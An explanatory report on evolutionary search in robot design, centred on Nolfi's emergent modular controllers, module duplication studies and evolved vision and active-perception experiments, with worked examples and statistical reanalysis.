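# Why evolutionary search finds designs its designers did not plan

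## What is evolutionary search, and what does a designer expect from it?

Evolutionary search is a method of designing things by computer. A program makes a set of random candidate designs, scores what each one does, and copies the better ones with small random changes. It then repeats the scoring and copying, often hundreds or thousands of times. The idea comes from biology, where inheritance, variation and selection produce working organisms without a plan. Researchers have used the method to produce robot controllers, electronic circuits, lenses and repairs to faulty software.

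One reason to use evolutionary search is that designing a system by hand gets harder as the system grows more complex. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff argued that this makes robot control systems prohibitively difficult to design by hand, and they proposed artificial evolution as an alternative. Evolved designs often work, and they often surprise the people who set up the search. They may lack parts that an engineer would have drawn first, or use several parts for a job that an engineer would have given to one. The surprise comes partly from the search procedure and partly from the expectations that engineers bring to it.

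### One generation by hand

Suppose three pumps must together deliver 6 litres a minute to a tank. Each pump can run at 0, 1, 2 or 3 litres a minute. Two bits can encode one pump's setting (00, 01, 10 or 11), so a six-bit string describes a whole design. The string 110100 means that the first pump runs at 3 litres a minute, the second at 1 and the third at 0.

The string is the *genotype*, which the program copies and mutates. The three pumps running at their settings are the *phenotype*, the working design that the program builds from the string. The rule that turns a genotype into a phenotype, here "read the bits in pairs", is the *encoding*. The *fitness function* is the automatic score that determines which candidates reproduce. For the pumps, it is 6 minus the gap between the total flow and 6, so a total of 6 scores 6 and a total of 4 scores 4.

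The program starts with four random strings, keeps the best two and copies each twice. During copying it sometimes flips a bit, which is a mutation.

| Round | Genotype | Settings | Total | Score | Origin or fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 010010 | 1, 0, 2 | 3 | 3 | dropped |
| Start | 110100 | 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 | copied twice |
| Start | 000100 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | dropped |
| Start | 101100 | 2, 3, 0 | 5 | 5 | copied twice |
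| Next | 101100 | 2, 3, 0 | 5 | 5 | exact copy of 101100 |
| Next | 101101 | 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 6 | 101100 with the last bit flipped |
| Next | 110000 | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 110100 with the fourth bit flipped |
| Next | 111100 | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 6 | 110100 with the third bit flipped |

The average score rises from 3.25 to 5 in one round, although one of the three mutations was harmful. Two designs now have full marks. An engineer would probably have set all three pumps to 2, but neither design does this. Ten of the 64 possible strings total 6, and only one of them is the equal split. The score depends only on the total, so the procedure does not favour the equal split over the other nine.

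This procedure works better than guessing because it gives credit for partial success. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500. A fitness function that gives 5 points for a near miss and 1 point for a bad miss provides similar feedback. The feedback is seldom as clear in a real design, because the best setting for one component usually depends on the settings of others.

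### The same loop with a robot

Real searches differ from the pump example mainly in size. In *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, Nolfi (1996) evolved controllers for a wheeled robot, 55 mm across, that had to pick up small cylinders in a walled arena and drop them outside. Each controller was a neural network, which is a set of simple units joined by links. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A *neural-network controller* takes sensor readings as input and outputs motor commands.

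In the simplest of Nolfi's networks, seven input units received the sensor readings. Four output units set the speeds of the two wheels and triggered the gripper's pick-up and release routines. Connecting every input to every output took 28 weights, and each output unit also had a constant, called a bias, for a total of 32 numbers. Nolfi encoded each number in eight bits, so the genotype was 256 bits long.

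A run began with 100 random genotypes. The program built a network from each one and used it to control a simulated robot for up to 15 trials of 200 actions. It then made five copies of the genotype of each of the 20 highest-scoring networks and replaced 2 per cent of the bits with random new ones. About half of the replacements matched the old bit, so roughly 1 per cent of the bits changed. Nolfi repeated this for 1,000 generations, then loaded the best controllers into the physical robot. He also tried crossover, which joins the first part of one genotype to the last part of another, but it gave no better results.

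A run of this length scores 100,000 candidates. There are about 10^77 strings of 256 bits, so the search examines almost none of them. The result depends on the random starting strings and on which small changes happen to raise the score.

### Why engineers divide a problem into parts

An engineer with the same task would begin by dividing it. Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, attributed this habit to the limits of calculation. To design a circuit on paper without any restrictions, a person would have to track the equations for every electrical and electromagnetic interaction between every piece of metal and silicon in it, which nobody can do. Designers therefore break the system into parts small enough to understand one at a time, and restrict how the parts can affect each other until those interactions are understandable too. They then repeat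 both steps at higher levels, treating each finished assembly as a part of something larger. Thompson, who had evolved a circuit on a chip without these restrictions, pointed out that an evolutionary program does not need them because it tests the effect of each change instead of deriving it from theory.

Simon gave the divided kind of system a precise form, which he called near-decomposability. His example is a well-insulated building. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose a square table has a row and a column for each cubicle, with cubicles in the same room next to each other, and each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of difference in temperature. The large numbers then fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is zero or very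 small. Over a few hours, each room settles to its own temperature almost independently of the others. Over several days, the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building.

The advantage to a designer is being able to work on one room and ignore most of what goes on elsewhere. Simon's blocks also illustrate a *structural module*, a group of components with dense connections to each other and sparse connections to the rest. A *functional module* is a part that does one identifiable job largely independently of the rest. *Emergence of functional modularity in robots* (Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues, 1998) uses "functional modularity" for a match between specific behaviours and structural units. Engineers aim for that match, but it does not come automatically. A controller can have structural modules without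 functional ones if it contains two separate clusters of units that both contribute to everything the robot does.

Simon also thought that evolution would favour divided systems, because among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve." He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each, and whose unfinished work falls apart when they are interrupted. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, combines these into larger groups of ten, and makes a watch from ten of those, so she loses little at each interruption. Assuming a 1 per cent chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000, which still supports his argument.

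Simon's argument applies most directly to things that assemble from loose pieces, so it gives a weaker reason to expect modules from a computer search. In his parable, an unfinished design without stable parts is lost. But Nolfi's program stores the entire genotype and copies it almost intact, so a mediocre controller with no separable parts can survive into the next round and improve there.

Roboticists at the time disagreed about how to divide up the problem of building an autonomous robot. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, observed that all approaches begin by breaking the problem into pieces, then solve each piece and combine the solutions. The usual pieces formed a chain of sensing, mapping the world, planning, carrying out the plan and controlling the motors, and every link had to exist before the robot could do anything. Brooks divided the problem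 by behaviour instead. His lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects, the next makes it wander, the next sends it towards distant places that look reachable, and higher layers build maps and reason about objects. The builder finishes and debugs one layer, leaves it unchanged, and adds another that can override its outputs. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described the result as a set of independent "activity producers", each connected directly to the world through its own perception and action.

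This behaviour-based plan became the standard of comparison for evolved robots. As Nolfi described it, the designer lists basic behaviours such as "approach" and "avoid", gives each one a module, and adds a mechanism that selects the right module at the right time. Learning could fill in some of the detail. Nolfi cites a food-collecting robot for which Colombetti, Dorigo and Borghi chose the behaviours (leave the nest, get food, reach the nest, avoid obstacles), trained most of the modules separately, and then trained a coordinator. They divided the task themselves, but suggested at the end of their paper that the structure of the modules should also be learned.

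### What the designer specifies and what the designer only expects

The designer limits an evolutionary search through several choices. The encoding determines which designs are possible. For example, if the genotype lists only a network's weights, the search cannot add units to the network. The fitness function determines what counts as better. The test conditions determine which situations can affect the score, and their influence is easy to underestimate.

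Nolfi's robots show how much the conditions of the trials matter. He gave credit for each object a robot released outside the arena, and much less for picking one up. The evolved robots still failed to avoid other objects while carrying one. Nolfi first tried penalizing this failure, but placing a new object in front of the robot each time it picked one up worked much better. The situation had been so rare in the trials that the robots' handling of it hardly affected their scores.

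The *intended architecture* is the set of parts the designer expects the solution to have, each with a particular job. For the arena task, Nolfi could list the likely jobs in advance: explore while avoiding the walls, recognise an object and line up with it, pick it up, carry it towards a wall while avoiding other objects, recognise the wall and line up with it, and let go. An engineer would readily turn this list into a diagram with one box per job. But the fitness function doesn't include the list, and a network with no parts matching the boxes can earn the same score as one that has them.

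A designer who wants a separate network for each job can make that architecture part of the specification, either by building it into the encoding or by making the score depend on structure as well as behaviour. Otherwise, the designer's expected architecture is a prediction about what the search will find, and it can be wrong even if every instruction in the program works as intended.

### Three kinds of unexpected outcome

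Surprising results from evolutionary search are of at least three kinds, and people often run them together. The pumps are enough to separate them.

The design 3, 3, 0 got full marks. If the job was to bring 6 litres a minute into a tank, this is a case where an *unplanned structure does the job*, because the design differs from the equal split only in its structure.

Now suppose that each pump waters a different field and the farmer wants all three fields wet, but the designer scored only the total flow. The same design gets the same score and leaves one field dry. Here the *design meets the score without doing the job*, because the score doesn't measure everything the designer wanted.

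Suppose instead that the pumps exist only in a simulator, and a bug counts the third pump's flow twice. The design 0, 0, 3 then scores a perfect 6, but real pumps at those settings would deliver only 3 litres. This *design exploits a flaw in the simulator or the test*. Such flaws are one cause of the *reality gap*, the loss of performance when a design evolved in simulation runs on a physical machine. Ordinary inaccuracy in the simulator can also cause a gap.

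*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) sorts researchers' anecdotes in a similar way and adds a group for results that resemble biology. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A designer can rewrite a bad score or repair a faulty simulator, but an unplanned structure that does the job needs no repair. The harder question is why selection arrived at that structure when a competent engineer would have chosen another. This report is mainly about designs of this kind.

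The designer's surprise does not show which of the three has occurred. Lehman and colleagues treat surprise as subjective, so an outcome is surprising when it differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. To classify a result, somebody has to look in each field for water and run the design on real pumps. If the design passes, they compare its working parts with the intended architecture. This comparison is most reliable when the designer wrote the architecture down before the search began.

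## Did an evolved robot divide its work as its designer expected?

Nolfi designed a controller for the arena-clearing robot that divided the work between two networks. One was to find and pick up a cylinder, and the other was to carry it to a wall and drop it outside. He evolved controllers of this type and four others, including one in which the search determined the division of work. Controllers of that last type did best on the physical robot, and their modules did not correspond to the jobs an engineer would have listed.

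### The robot and its five networks

The robot was a Khepera, a miniature research model from Lausanne with two driven wheels and a gripper on a movable arm. Nolfi used its six front infrared sensors, which detect objects up to about 40 mm away, and a light beam across the gripper that detects whether it is holding anything. Every tenth of a second, the controller used these seven readings to set four outputs, two for the wheel speeds and two for triggering the pick-up and release routines. Each wheel had 21 possible speeds, from full reverse to full forward. The pick-up and release routines were ready-made, so the arm movements did not have to evolve.

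The arena measured 60 by 35 cm and contained five cylinders, each 2.3 cm across. White paper covered the cylinders and the walls, and their infrared readings differed only slightly. A robot with an empty gripper should approach a cylinder and avoid a wall. With a full gripper it should do the opposite, although only one of its seven readings has changed. Nolfi expected a network that could switch between modules to learn such different responses to similar readings more easily than a single uniform network.

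He tried five types of network, all with the same inputs and outputs.

| Network | Nolfi's label | Internal organisation | Evolved numbers | Genotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | Every input connects directly to every output | 32 | 256 bits |
| Hidden-layer | B | Four extra units sit between inputs and outputs | 52 | 416 bits |
| Recurrent | C | Two extra outputs return as inputs at the next step, which provides a memory | 60 | 480 bits |
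| Gripper-split | D | One plain network runs when the gripper is empty, another when it is full | 60 | 480 bits |
| Competing-module | E | Two modules compete for control of each output | 128 | 1,024 bits |

The engineer chose to split the network by the state of the gripper. Nolfi called this division arbitrary but thought it the most reasonable one, because the robot has to behave so differently in the two states. Evolution still set all the weights within each half.

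The competing-module network, which Nolfi called an "emergent modular architecture", had eight modules, two for each of the four outputs. Each module had an output unit and a selector unit, and both received all seven sensor readings. At every step, the module in each pair with the more active selector controlled the motor. For example, if the two modules for the left wheel have output values of +8 and −3, and their selectors are at 0.6 and 0.7, the wheel runs at −3. A tenth of a second later, the readings have changed and the other module may take control.

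The genotype did not assign modules to particular jobs. With two choices for each of four outputs, a controller could use up to 16 combinations of modules, or only one if the same selectors always won. Nolfi fixed the number of modules available and the rule for choosing between them. The search determined the weights, how many of the modules a controller used, and when it used them.

Nolfi ran the 1,000-generation procedure described earlier ten separate times for each type, or 50 times in total. The weights stayed fixed while a robot was running, so it did not learn within a trial.

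### Results in simulation and on the real robot

In simulation, Nolfi counted the trials, out of 15, in which a robot picked up an object and released it outside the arena. Every type of network evolved the full sequence. The competing-module networks did better than the others from a few generations in until about generation 500. In statistical comparisons made every hundred generations, they were significantly better than all the other types at generation 199. By generation 999 the other types performed about as well, except for the plain network, which was significantly worse than the rest.

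This may be because each output of the plain network depends on a single weighted sum, whereas the other four types can all combine several. The robot should approach an object if it is a cylinder and the gripper is empty, or if it is a wall and the gripper is full. This is an "exclusive or" rule, which no single weighted sum of object type and gripper state can reproduce. The robot's actual task did not fit this rule exactly, because it had no sensor that directly distinguished walls from cylinders.

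Nolfi then loaded the best controller from the last generation of each run into the Khepera. Each controller had 5,000 steps, a little over eight minutes, to remove all five cylinders. It failed if it made a mistake such as crashing into a wall, trying to grasp a wall or trying to release one cylinder on top of another. Seven of the ten competing-module controllers passed, compared with only one or two out of ten for each of the other types.

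Nolfi concluded that the competing-module controllers were more robust and lost less performance when moved from simulation to hardware. That is plausible, but the five-object test on the Khepera robot was also longer and stricter than the trials during evolution, which ended as soon as the robot had delivered one object. His paper gives no simulated result for the five-object test, so some of the controllers that failed on the Khepera might also have failed in the simulator.

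### What the modules did

To find out how the successful controllers worked, Nolfi used Sharkey and Heemskerk's distinction between two ways of describing behaviour. A *distal description* names behaviour as an observer sees it, for example "avoid the wall". A *proximal description* gives the motor response to each sensor state, for example "when the right-hand sensors read high, run the right wheel faster than the left". This rule turns the robot left, and an observer who sees a wall on its right will call that avoidance.

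A distal description depends on more than the controller, because the same rule can produce different behaviour in a different room or on a robot with different sensors. Each movement also changes what the sensors read next, which leads to a new movement. Because of this loop, even a *reactive controller*, which has no memory and responds only to the present readings, can produce a long and orderly sequence of actions. The loop also makes some sensor states far more important than others. A bad response may trap the robot in a useless cycle, but it does no harm if the robot's own movements keep it from ever reaching the state that triggers it.

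Nolfi first checked whether controllers matched the distal description, with different modules for picking up, releasing, avoiding or identifying an object. They did not. One of the most successful controllers used a single module each for the left wheel, pick-up and release. Only the right wheel switched between its two modules. The robot used both of these while searching and while carrying an object, and while approaching and while avoiding cylinders and walls.

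The proximal description explained the switching better. Nolfi considered 14,400 situations, combining 180 orientations and 20 distances of the robot relative to a wall or a cylinder, with the gripper empty or full. For each he plotted the motor responses and which module controlled the right wheel. One module took over when an object was within about 30 mm and no more than about 100 degrees to either side of straight ahead. This region was much larger for walls than for cylinders, and slightly larger when the gripper was empty. The right wheel ran backwards while this module had control and nearly always ran forwards otherwise.

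So, in effect, one module drove the right wheel forwards and the other drove it backwards. An engineer would be unlikely to list "reverse the right wheel when something is near" as one of the robot's jobs, but several of the jobs require it. Reversing the right wheel while the left wheel goes forwards turns the robot away from a wall during the search and away from a cylinder during carrying. The gripper affected the right wheel mainly in a small range of situations, when an object was close and straight ahead. In those situations, the weights inside the modules gave the wheel a different speed depending on whether the gripper was full.

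This controller was simpler than most. On average, the evolved controllers used about six of the eight modules and about five of the 16 combinations, and Nolfi found the more elaborate ones hard to interpret. He reported that in these too, in general, several modules contributed to each named behaviour, and the controllers mostly switched modules where similar readings required very different responses. He based this on plots of individual robots and did not measure how closely modules and behaviours matched.

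### Why the named jobs made poor modules

Nolfi gave two explanations for the mismatch. One is that behaviours with different names require mostly the same responses. The robot should approach cylinders when searching and walls when carrying, but it can tell the two apart only from a small number of positions (the next section covers how it gets into those positions). Everywhere else, there is no reason for it to respond differently in the two phases. A gripper-split network therefore has to acquire the same responses twice. If a mutation improves how its searching half steers along a wall, a similar improvement has to evolve separately in the carrying half.

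The other explanation is that a designer's division of the work can make the modules simple by moving the hard part of the problem into the selector, the mechanism that chooses between them. Suppose a designer provides one module each for approaching a cylinder, avoiding a cylinder, approaching a wall and avoiding a wall. Each module is easy to build or evolve, but the selector has to determine at every moment whether the object ahead is a wall or a cylinder, and the sensor readings usually aren't enough to tell. In the competing-module network, selectors and outputs evolve together, so selection can favour divisions that keep both simple.

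The difficulty of selection does not explain the results of the gripper-split network, because its selector was the light beam across the gripper, which does not require classifying objects. If the design of that network held it back, the more likely cause is having to acquire shared responses twice. The difficulty of selection also cannot explain why the competing-module controller described above did not divide its work by gripper state. Every selector in that controller received the gripper reading, and a large enough weight on that input would have produced the engineer's division.

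Nolfi concluded that in behaviour-based robotics, a list of behaviours is an unreliable guide to where the controller needs divisions. The designer sees only the distal description, the robot's behaviour as an observer sees it, and in all but trivial cases this has a complicated relation to the robot's sensor readings. If the designer has already fixed what each module is for, that choice still constrains the controller even when the modules are trained afterwards. Nolfi allowed that this might hold mainly for neural networks, which have difficulty changing their response abruptly because they compute it from sums of weighted inputs.

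### How strong is the comparison?

The mismatch and the better performance of the competing-module network are separate findings. The evidence for better performance is weaker than "seven against one or two" makes it sound, partly because there were only ten controllers of each type.

An exact test can compare the ten competing-module controllers, seven of which succeeded, with the ten of a type that had one success. If the choice between the two types made no difference, the eight successes would be equally likely to fall among the 20 controllers in any of 125,970 ways. In 1,200 of those ways, exactly seven successes go to the competing-module group, and in 45 all eight do. The probability of a result at least this lopsided in the group's favour is therefore 1,245 in 125,970, or about 0.010. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the figure to 0.020.

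Against a type with two successes, the same calculation gives 0.070, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even 0.020 is unconvincing after correcting for four such comparisons. The evidence is stronger when the other four types are combined. They had between four and eight successes in 40 attempts, which gives a probability between 0.0003 and 0.0045. The competing-module type very probably did better on the robot than the others taken together, but the evidence that it beat the gripper-split type in particular is much weaker.

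Size is another possible cause. The competing-module genotype had 1,024 bits, and the gripper-split genotype had 480. Nolfi pointed out that a longer genotype gives the search a larger space to explore, which makes the early lead more impressive. But extra weights also let a network produce a wider range of responses and may make working controllers easier to find.

Olsen and Fowles (2003) raised this objection in *Giving Nolfi a Fair Fight* and tried to remove the difference in size. They were students working with a different simulator and no physical robot. They gave a hidden-layer network ten hidden units, so that it had 124 weights and biases to the competing-module network's 128. They also tested an Elman network, whose hidden units feed back into themselves and so carry a memory of earlier readings. It had seven hidden units and, by their count, 116 weights and biases, although a standard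 Elman network with that many hidden units would have 137.

The competing-module network again evolved a working strategy quickly. After 75 generations, the robot with the hidden-layer network was still driving forward and grasping at whatever it ran into, which suggests that the competing-module network's early lead does not come from size alone. The Elman network eventually scored highest. Its robot followed the walls, picked up any object in its path and dropped it outside.

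That last result is hard to interpret. Olsen and Fowles reported a bug that reduced all scores to zero after about 70 generations, and they had to restart the Elman run after a crash. The Elman controllers also learned to herd several objects at once by opening and closing the gripper very fast, which worked only because the simulated gripper moved instantly and simulated objects could overlap. The study does not show whether a network with memory would beat the competing-module type on a real Khepera.

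Nolfi's experiment also included only one hand-made division. The gripper-split network switched all four outputs together, while the competing-module network could switch each one separately. A fairer comparison would give both networks the same number of modules and the same separate switches, and let the designer control the switches in one of them. Without it, the gripper-split network's poor performance is evidence against one plausible plan, but weaker evidence against planning in general.

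Nolfi also shaped the search by adding the partial reward for picking up an object, the extra cylinders and the gripper routines. These measures applied to all five types, so they do not explain the differences between the types. Even though the partial reward marked out the same two phases as the gripper-split design, the modules of the successful controller did not line up with those phases.

The finding about the modules has some independent support. In the competing-module controllers of Olsen and Fowles, the behaviour had two obvious phases. The robot followed a wall until it found an object, then spun on the spot until it saw a wall and lunged at it. But the right wheel used the same module for avoiding obstacles, tracking objects and spinning, so the network was not divided in the way the behaviour was.

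### Modules that begin as copies

In all of these competing-module networks, both modules for each motor were present from the start, with unrelated random weights. Biological parts often begin as copies instead. When a gene duplicates, the two copies are identical at first, and one can take on part of the original's work while the other keeps the rest. In their 1998 work on functional modularity, Calabretta and colleagues simulated this process and found that adding modules one at a time could make modules correspond to behaviours.

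Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues examined why in *Duplication of modules facilitates the evolution of functional specialization* (2000). They used the same robot and task, but only in simulation, and compared the plain network, Nolfi's competing-module network and a new version that acquired its modules by duplication. The new version began with one module for each output. A mutation could switch on a gene that copied a module, including its weights, up to two modules per output. Further mutations could then make the copies differ.

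At the highest of the three duplication rates tested, these networks did as well as the ones with ready-made modules but improved slightly more slowly. At half that rate, they no longer did better than the plain network.

To measure specialisation, the researchers split the robot's task into two parts: finding and picking up a cylinder, and carrying it to a wall and releasing it. They ran the best controller from each of ten runs for 500 steps and tested whether the modules in control were related to the current part of the task.

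| | Ready-made modules | Duplicated modules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a significant relationship | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median strength (chi-squared) | 19 | 232 |
| Range | 2 to 439 | 32 to 496 |

Successive steps of the same robot are not independent, so the significance tests on individual robots probably overstate significance. The comparison between the two groups is more informative. An exact test comparing ten out of ten with five out of ten gives a p-value of 0.033, and the medians differ by a factor of about twelve.

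These figures also qualify Nolfi's original finding, even leaving duplication aside. Half of the controllers with ready-made modules showed some relationship between modules and the two phases, and in two of them the relationship was very strong. Nolfi had looked for modules that were each responsible for a named behaviour, whereas the later test could detect a module that only did more of its work in one phase than in the other.

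The researchers then traced one successful controller back through its ancestors, one per generation, to see how specialisation arose. Its modules for pick-up, release and the right wheel duplicated in generations 30, 52 and 91. The module for the left wheel duplicated last, and the steps after that took only four generations.

| Generation | Change in the left-wheel modules | Effect |
|---|---|---|
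| 329 | The module duplicates | None, since the two modules are identical |
| 330 | Two weights change in the second module's selector | The modules almost always alternate according to whether the robot is carrying something, but their outputs are still identical |
| 331 | One weight in the second module's output unit rises from 4.04 to 4.67 | The robot's performance improves |
| 332 | The second selector's weight for the gripper sensor goes from −9.06 to about 1, and its bias from −8.27 to about −8.6 | The modules switch every time the robot picks up or releases an object |

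The change in generation 330 had no visible effect on the robot's behaviour, but it mattered later. Once the two modules were active in different phases, a mutation in one could improve its phase without affecting the other. Calabretta and colleagues checked this by altering the controller from generation 331. Performance fell when they restored the old weight of 4.04, and also when they put the new weight into both modules. The new weight helped only in the phase that the second module controlled.

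The published weights also show why the switch in generation 332 was so clean. Let s₃ and s₄ be the readings of the third and fourth infrared sensors, between 0 and 1, and let g be 1 when the gripper is full and 0 when it is empty. The remaining weights are the same in both selectors and cancel out. The input to the second selector then exceeds the input to the first by about

−0.3 + 0.2s₃ − 5.3s₄ + 10.1g.

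When the gripper is empty, this value is negative whatever the infrared sensors read, so the first module controls the left wheel. The second module controls it when the gripper is full, because the value is then always above 4. For this wheel, evolution had arrived at the engineer's division by gripper state.

The evolved network reached the engineer's division in a way that avoided the problem Nolfi had identified. His gripper-split network started with two sets of random weights and had to evolve the shared responses in each. Here, the second module started with everything the first had acquired over 329 generations. By generation 332, the output units of the two modules still differed in only one of their eight numbers, roughly as one would expect if searching and carrying require nearly the same responses. This suggests that the engineer's division was workable but that random weights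 were a poor starting point for it.

Ready-made modules make this route less likely. Their outputs differ from the start, so a mutation that changes when they switch immediately changes what the robot does, usually for the worse if the controller already works. Calabretta and colleagues also suggested that specialisation is hard to reverse. Once the selectors and outputs have adapted to each other, a mutation that disturbs the arrangement tends to lower the score.

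Even the duplicated modules did not divide the work into one module per job. They matched the phases only statistically, with some modules mainly responsible for one phase and others contributing less to it. Schrum describes something similar in simulated robots that evolved to navigate hallways and to forage. One robot had two controllers available in both tasks. It relied mostly on the first in the hallways and mostly on the second when foraging, but used both in each task. Another had three controllers, and in the hallways it switched rapidly between two of them, mainly to turn corners. Turning a corner is more like reversing a wheel, as Nolfi's robot did, than like a task a designer would specify.

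Specialisation did not make the arena-clearing robots better at their task. After 1,000 generations, the controllers with duplicated modules and those with ready-made ones performed equally well in simulation. Calabretta and colleagues thought that the unspecialised controllers might already be close to the best possible score, and said that further experiments would have to settle whether specialisation helps on harder problems. On this task, the fitness function favoured neither arrangement by much, and which one evolved depended largely on whether a motor's second module began as a copy of the first or as random numbers.

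## How can a robot do without a part the task seems to need?

The arena-clearing robot's controllers were not divided as an engineer would have divided them, but the robot still had to treat walls and cylinders differently. Nolfi gave a simpler version of this problem to a robot whose controller had no component for telling the two apart, and the robot solved it. It could do so because each movement changed its next sensor readings. Through this *sensory-motor loop*, a robot's body and surroundings can perform a function that an engineer would assign to a component.

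### Staying near a cylinder without recognising it

In *Evolving Emergent Behaviours*, Nolfi describes a Khepera robot in a walled arena with one randomly placed cylinder. The cylinder stood for food, and the robot had to find it and stay close to it. To an observer, this task has three steps: explore until an obstacle is ahead, determine whether it is a wall or the cylinder, and then avoid the wall or approach the cylinder. An engineer would probably build a classifier for the second step and use its output to choose between approach and avoid routines.

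The second step is difficult because, as in the arena-clearing task, walls and cylinders often give the same readings. This limits any classifier that works from one reading at a time. Suppose the two objects are equally common and 60 per cent of readings are equally likely to come from either. The best possible classifier would get half of these readings right and all of the others, so it would be correct 70 per cent of the time. More training or a larger network could not raise that figure, because the ambiguous readings do not contain the information needed to distinguish the objects.

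The evolved controller connected six front infrared sensors directly to the two wheel motors through just 12 links, and evolution set the weights. It did not classify objects as walls or cylinders. Because it was reactive, it had to respond identically to identical readings, whichever object caused them. Even so, in every repetition of the experiment, the robots moved away from walls and tended to stay beside the cylinder, rocking back and forth or from left to right.

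Nolfi summarised the controller's responses in four rules:

- move forward when no sensor is active
- turn left when the right-hand sensors are active
- turn right when the left-hand sensors are active
- move backward when the front sensors are active

The same rules work for both objects because their different shapes make the same movement lead to different readings. Suppose reading A could come from a wall or a cylinder, and the robot responds by rolling forward. This might produce reading B in front of a cylinder and reading C in front of a wall. If the robot backs up at B and turns at C, it behaves differently at the two objects from then on, even though its controller has no record of which one it met.

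Near the cylinder, moving forward changes the sensor readings so that the robot then moves backward, and the cycle repeats. Nolfi calls this a *behavioural attractor*, a series of movements that keeps the robot close to the object. A robot with one front sensor shows why such a cycle is stable. Suppose the sensor's reading s is 2 at a distance of 30 mm, 3 at 20 mm and 4 at 10 mm, and the robot's forward speed is 6 − 2s. At 30 mm it moves forward at speed 2, at 10 mm it backs up at speed 2, and at 20 mm it stops. It therefore moves towards 20 mm from either side. If it reacts in coarse steps, it overshoots and rocks around that point. The controller does not store the 20 mm distance, and with a shinier object the resting point would be farther away.

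This one-sensor robot would also come to rest in front of a wall. Nolfi's robot also had sensors on both sides, and its turning responses took it away from walls. He stressed that the exact amounts matter, such as how sharply the robot turns when its right-hand sensors are active. To see their combined effect, he released an evolved robot at random positions for 500 steps and plotted its movements within 45 mm of each object. The plots showed that the robot avoided walls and stayed close to the cylinder.

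An ambiguous reading does little harm if the robot responds by moving to where its readings are less ambiguous. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, describe this as active perception. They report that the controllers evolved in simulation, where they were scored on time spent near the cylinder, and also succeeded on the physical robot.

To earn that score, the robot only had to be in the right place. If it also had to flash a lamp whenever it was beside a cylinder, a reactive controller might flash the lamp at walls too, because walls and cylinders produce some of the same sensor readings. An observer could identify the object from the robot's path over the next minute, but a controller without memory can't use that path.

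### Telling a triangle from a rectangle with two patches of light

Vision seems to need a recognition component even more. Cliff and Noble observed in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines* that most work in machine vision emphasises internal representations of the objects and events the system perceives. On that approach, a robot that must go to a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle would first build a description of each shape and then compare the descriptions.

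Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, gave this task to a robot that hung from an overhead frame. Motors on the frame moved it around a real, mostly dark arena as if it had two wheels. Its camera produced an image of 64 by 64 points, but the controller received only three numbers, each the average brightness of one circular patch on a scale from 0 to 15. One part of the genotype set the size and position of the patches, and another set the units and links of the controller's network, so the robot's eye and controller evolved together.

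Both targets, a triangle and a rectangle, were 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high. The robot scored more as it approached the triangle, earned triple credit once it was close, and lost points when it was close to the rectangle. Good controllers appeared after about 15 generations. The best one used only two of the three patches, and its responses could be listed in a small table.

| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Movement |
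|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | Rotate |
| Bright | Dark | Rotate |
| Fairly bright | Fairly bright | Rotate |
| Bright | Bright | Rotate |
| Dark | Bright | Go straight |

The robot turned on the spot until only the second patch was bright, and then drove forward. At first it often lined up on the edge of the rectangle. As it got closer, the rectangle filled both patches and the robot turned away, towards the triangle. The triangle also grew in view and brightened the first patch, but a slight turn darkened that patch again while the second stayed bright, so the robot continued on almost the same path. This probably happened because the triangle's sides slope and the rectangle's are vertical, so two suitably placed patches can straddle the triangle's edge more easily than the rectangle's.

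This controller reached the triangle from all four starting positions in the test and behaved similarly from many others near the far wall. Harvey and colleagues described a single run and gave no overall success rate, so it is unclear how often a search would find such a controller. They had also guided the search by choosing an ancestor for the population. Two earlier runs from random populations, on the simpler task of approaching a large white target, made little progress in 15 generations. They then watched 30 random controllers, picked one whose movement changed when the target came into view, and started again from copies of it. The triangle experiment began with descendants of that controller.

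Some earlier controllers show the risk of using so little information. They had evolved to approach a narrow white target but also relied on other bright features of the arena. When the researchers moved the starting point or the target, these robots tended to chase spots of reflected light on the walls. The best controller for the narrow target was more general and could follow a white cylinder that the researchers pushed around the arena, although no moving target had appeared during its evolution.

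That controller also used a software error, which had disabled the touch sensors and left one of their input units producing random noise. The evolved network fed this noise into two linked feedback loops that made the robot turn on the spot when it saw nothing bright.

Later experiments dealt with some of the fragility. Meyer and colleagues report that in simulations with much noisier lighting and no fixed number of visual inputs, evolution produced highly robust controllers for telling targets apart. *What if Eye...?* (2025) studies a biological question by evolving the physical structure of the eye together with the neural processing behind it in simulated agents. It finds that the demands of the environment drive the evolution of vision. This is consistent with the triangle experiment, where the useful positions for the patches depended on the shapes the robot had to separate.

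### When the present readings are not enough

A reactive controller fails when two situations need different actions but give the same sensor readings, and the robot cannot tell them apart by moving. Meyer and colleagues describe such a task, which Jakobi set for a Khepera robot. The robot drove down a corridor, passed through a beam of light from one side, and came to a T-junction, where it had to turn towards the side the light had come from. By then its sensors no longer detected the light, so Jakobi used recurrent networks, which have a memory. Reliable controllers evolved in simulation within about 1,000 generations and performed the task on the physical robot.

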